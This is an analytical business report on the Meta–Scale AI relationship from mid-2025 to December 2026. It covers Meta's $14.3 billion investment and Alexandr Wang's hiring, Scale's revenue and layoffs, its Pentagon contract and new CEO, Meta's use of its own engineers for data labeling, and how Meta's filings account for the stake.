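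If Meta was already a customer of Surge AI and Mercor before it invested in Scale, their presence in August could not be a reaction to disappointment with the deal. TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025), a summary of a June 24 interview, reports that Mercor's clients include six of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla), but does not name the missing one. Meta was spending heavily on language models and is a less likely omission than Tesla or Apple. The interview took place 12 days after Scale announced the deal, which left little time for Meta to have signed up in response. Meta was therefore probably already a Mercor customer before the deal, though this is an inference from a boast.

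The ordinary practice of buying from several vendors does not explain why Meta's researchers reportedly preferred Surge AI and Mercor to Scale AI. It is unusual for researchers to dislike a vendor in which their company has just invested $14.3 billion.

This is less strange if Meta made the deal mainly to get Wang, as several accounts had suggested in June. Just after Mayer's departure, TBPN Digest argued that Meta was betting on Wang's ability to build a leading AI lab, much more than on Scale's business. If so, Wang's researchers could buy data from any vendor without undermining the reason for the deal. But Wang was probably not all Meta wanted, since it also agreed to expand its data work with Scale. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* lists priority access to Scale's data operations among the things Meta obtained, although Droege said in July that Meta had no preferential access to anything.

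The evidence best fits a deal that Meta made largely to hire Wang, with a real data contract included, when it already used several vendors. TBD Lab's reported preference is consistent with this even if Meta as a whole did not cut its orders from Scale. TBD Lab is a small group and other teams at Meta also need data, so Scale could get nearly half its revenue from Meta and still supply very little of the data used in Meta's best models.

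## Autumn 2025 to December 2026: what became of the relationship

After the summer of 2025, Scale put most of its effort into selling AI applications to companies and governments, while Meta remained a shareholder and customer. Neither company published what Meta spent on Scale's data, so most of the evidence about the relationship comes indirectly from Scale's revenue and staffing and from Meta's accounts.

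### Scale after the first client exits

In early September 2025 Scale had more than 1,100 full-time employees, according to TBPN Digest (2025). The July layoffs should have left about 1,230, so Scale had probably lost more people over the summer. It had $1 billion on its balance sheet, about as much as its revenue for the year, so it could afford to do without some clients for a while.

Contractors on Outlier were already complaining of having less work. Business Insider also found that activity in the platform's main internal chatroom had dropped sharply since Meta's investment. Contractors work only when clients send orders, so they notice a lost client sooner than salaried staff do. But the drop in activity is ambiguous evidence. Some contractors had left over pay, and a shift from general work to expert data would leave many of the others without work even if clients were spending as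 much as before.

Scale's safety-testing work was also at risk. The company had been one of the main outside firms that red-teamed Big Tech's chatbots, which means its workers tried to provoke harmful answers. A lab that no longer trusts Scale with training tasks is unlikely to keep giving it unreleased models to test.

Scale's revenue nevertheless held up. Heath (2026) reported in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* that 2025 was the company's best year and that it had reached a billion-dollar annual run rate, which is a recent period's revenue projected over a full year. Scale signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter. If that was the second quarter, Meta's June agreement could account for much of the total.

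Scale's revenue grew by about $120 million, or 14%, in 2025, and some of that growth must have come from Meta. Forbes estimated that Meta had pledged to buy a little under $500 million of data a year. At that rate, Meta would have bought about $240 million in the second half of 2025, twice Scale's growth for the year. Revenue from other customers would therefore have fallen, unless Meta was already spending at about half the pledged rate before the deal, which is possible because it was an existing customer.

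### The Pentagon, new management and the applications business

Droege's first priority as chief executive was to move investment away from data labeling, according to Forbes. Scale would instead help government bodies and companies such as Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco build their own AI applications. In Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026), he argued that AI was often too unreliable for critical work in business, the military and government. The point is fair, but it also helps Scale sell its services, which are meant to make AI reliable.

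Based on published figures, Scale's government business grew fastest. On May 6, 2026, the Pentagon awarded Scale a $500 million contract to help it sift through data and make decisions, five times the size of a deal from September 2025 (Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026)). Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public-sector business, said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the earlier contract. The $500 million equals about half of Scale's 2025 revenue, but the Pentagon will presumably spend it over several years. As Reuters' sources had predicted in June 2025, Meta's stake evidently did not deter the Pentagon.

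Scale AI (2026) announced on July 30 that Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, would become chief executive on August 10. Droege had been interim chief executive for 14 months, and Forbes had reported as recently as May that people inside Scale saw him as its long-term leader. According to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026), the company expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months. DeSouza told Axios he expected the need for data labeling to keep growing too.

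The forecast is consistent with the data business growing or shrinking, since applications could overtake it either way. It implies that data still brought in more than half of Scale's revenue in July 2026. If total revenue was about $1 billion and applications brought in at least $100 million, as Droege had said the previous September, data revenue was between $500 million and $900 million. Meta's estimated pledge would be more than half of that and possibly nearly all of it.

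This range is rough, the estimate of the pledge is secondhand, and the pledged money may not all have been paid. But if the range is roughly right, Scale's data business had come to depend on Meta, and an overall retreat by Meta would have greatly reduced Scale's revenue. The 2025 total shows no such drop, and the 2026 total is not yet known.

### The December 2026 layoffs

On December 1, 2026, Scale named Paul Vogel, a former Spotify finance chief, as its next chief financial officer. In Scale AI's announcement, *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), deSouza described plans to "deepen our work with the world's leading AI labs." Two days later, Business Insider reported that Scale had laid off members of its frontier data team, which serves those labs.

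Faisal (2026) relays the report in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, published on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan. Scale confirmed the restructuring but did not say how many jobs it cut, and "dozens" came from a person familiar with the matter. Joe Osborne, a Scale spokesperson, said the company was still investing in the business and changing the team to suit the "evolving needs" of labs and other companies.

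Faisal puts Scale's full-time staff at roughly 1,300 in mid-2026 and describes this as a fall. That is fewer than the 1,430 or so Scale had before the July 2025 layoffs, but more than it appears to have had in September 2025. Scale had probably been hiring again, most likely for applications, as it had said it would. Dozens of people would be roughly 2% to 8% of a workforce of 1,300. Faisal also reports a 2026 revenue goal of more than $1 billion, which would be only slightly above the 2025 figure and about half of what Scale had forecast for 2025 before Meta's deal.

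Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the labs that the team helps, which would mean that both had come back. He gives no source, and he notes in the same article that several longtime clients paused their business after the deal. He may be describing the team's former clients. In its July announcement, Scale claimed that its data supported "many of the major frontier labs" but named none. One unsourced phrase is not enough to establish that Google or OpenAI returned, though a lab that left in 2025 could have placed a new order since.

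The layoffs could also mean that Meta was ordering less, since it may account for much of the data business, but they fit other explanations just as well. Faisal suggests that the biggest labs were doing more of their data work in-house, and smaller projects with more specialized workers may need fewer managers. Osborne's statement did not mention Meta.

### Meta's engineers as a source of training data

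By mid-2026, Meta was getting training data from its own employees. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute in a 6,500-person unit to which Meta had drafted engineers to label data. An employee hijacked a livestream open to thousands of staff to insult a senior executive, according to a recording heard by WIRED. Some staff called the unit "the gulag," and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious."

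Morale was already poor. Meta had announced about 8,000 job cuts in May, and Mark Zuckerberg had since admitted to mistakes in the company's AI overhaul (IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*, 2026). Later in June, Meta paused a separate program that collected employees' data to train AI, after employees objected on privacy grounds (IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'*, 2026).

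The dispute over the drafted engineers was about how Meta treated its staff. No link has been established between their assignments and Scale or any other vendor, so the assignments don't prove that Scale's data had failed. Meta had good reasons to use its own engineers whatever it thought of its vendors. They know how to write and judge difficult code, and they can work on an unreleased model without exposing it to an outside company. The unit had five times as many people as Scale had full-time employees, although by no means all of them were labeling data. If the work replaced outside orders for coding data, Surge AI and Mercor could have lost business as well as Scale.

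### The value of Meta's stake

Meta's accounts contain no sign that it gave up on Scale as an investment. The company records the stake at cost and changes that value only if it judges the stake impaired or if the same or similar Scale shares trade at an observable price. Its filings give totals for all the private-company shares it values this way, but no running value for Scale alone.

| Date | Cost of shares | Increases in value to date | Write-downs to date |
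|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | $6.34 billion | $300 million | $624 million |
| June 30, 2025 | $20.23 billion | $359 million | $624 million |
| December 31, 2025 | $20.27 billion | $429 million | $624 million |
| March 31, 2026 | $20.24 billion | $558 million | $624 million |

Scale accounts for $13.79 billion of the cost, or about two-thirds. Meta's filing for the quarter ending in March 2026 reported total write-downs of $624 million, the same as before it bought the stake. A write-down of Scale would have raised that total. The cost also held steady, so Meta is very unlikely to have sold a large part of its holding.

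The results for the next quarter are less detailed. Meta (2026) reported that its total private investments rose from $28.41 billion in March to $30.16 billion in June. This increase of $1.75 billion exceeded the $1.13 billion it spent on new investments. Its net interest and other expense, where a write-down would normally appear, was only $19 million. These totals could include a multibillion-dollar loss on Scale only if similarly large gains elsewhere offset it.

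Meta's stake may no longer be worth what the company paid. Business Insider reported in 2025 that investors had significantly lowered their valuations of Scale. Those were private estimates rather than prices from actual trades, so Meta could leave its own figure unchanged without contradicting them. The $29 billion valuation from June 2025 was still the latest confirmed one in December 2026, according to *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026).

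Meta did not buy the rest of Scale. The FTC's case over Instagram and WhatsApp had reportedly discouraged it from acquiring Scale outright, but a court ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. The FTC appealed in January 2026. At the 2025 valuation, the other 51% would have cost about $15 billion, while Meta spent $1.67 billion on all its private investments in the first half of 2026.

The accounts are much less useful on data purchases. In March 2026 Meta had $237.67 billion of contracts it could not cancel, mostly for cloud computing, servers, data centers and hardware. Its note on these commitments does not mention Scale. Even if the Forbes estimate is right, Meta's remaining pledge through 2030 would be about 1% of that total, too small to require a separate listing.

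### Supplier, customer and chairman in late 2026

Meta's dealings with the vendors that TBD Lab's researchers reportedly preferred are harder to trace. The end of Mercor's Musen project gives little indication of whether Meta placed another order. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 put it on course for more than $1.2 billion over the year, above the goal Faisal reports for Scale. It is unclear how much of that revenue came from Meta, or whether Surge AI kept Meta's business.

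Wang's position had changed less than Scale's. He was still Meta's chief AI officer in October 2026, when he and Zuckerberg appeared on a podcast hosted by Stripe cofounder John Collison. According to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Meta's finance chief had warned that failure of their AI effort would be "very, very bad in financial terms," and the bet was worth more than $100 billion. Even $500 million a year for Scale's data is small next to that, so Meta would have little reason to make its researchers use data they considered worse just to get value from the contract.

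Wang also chaired Scale's board. This did not break Scale's 2025 promise that he would stay out of daily management, but boards choose chief executives, and Wang publicly endorsed deSouza as the best person for the job when Scale appointed him. This does not prove that Meta controlled the choice, because Meta's shares still carried no votes and Wang was Scale's founder as well as a Meta executive. However, a rival lab thinking of returning to Scale would have had to accept that the head of Meta's AI work chaired its supplier's board.

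Meta remained a Scale customer. On December 1, 2026, Estrada listed it among the company's clients, alongside EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of War. Meta was the only developer of leading AI models on the list. Such lists are selective. This one gives no amounts and does not show which of Meta's teams were buying.
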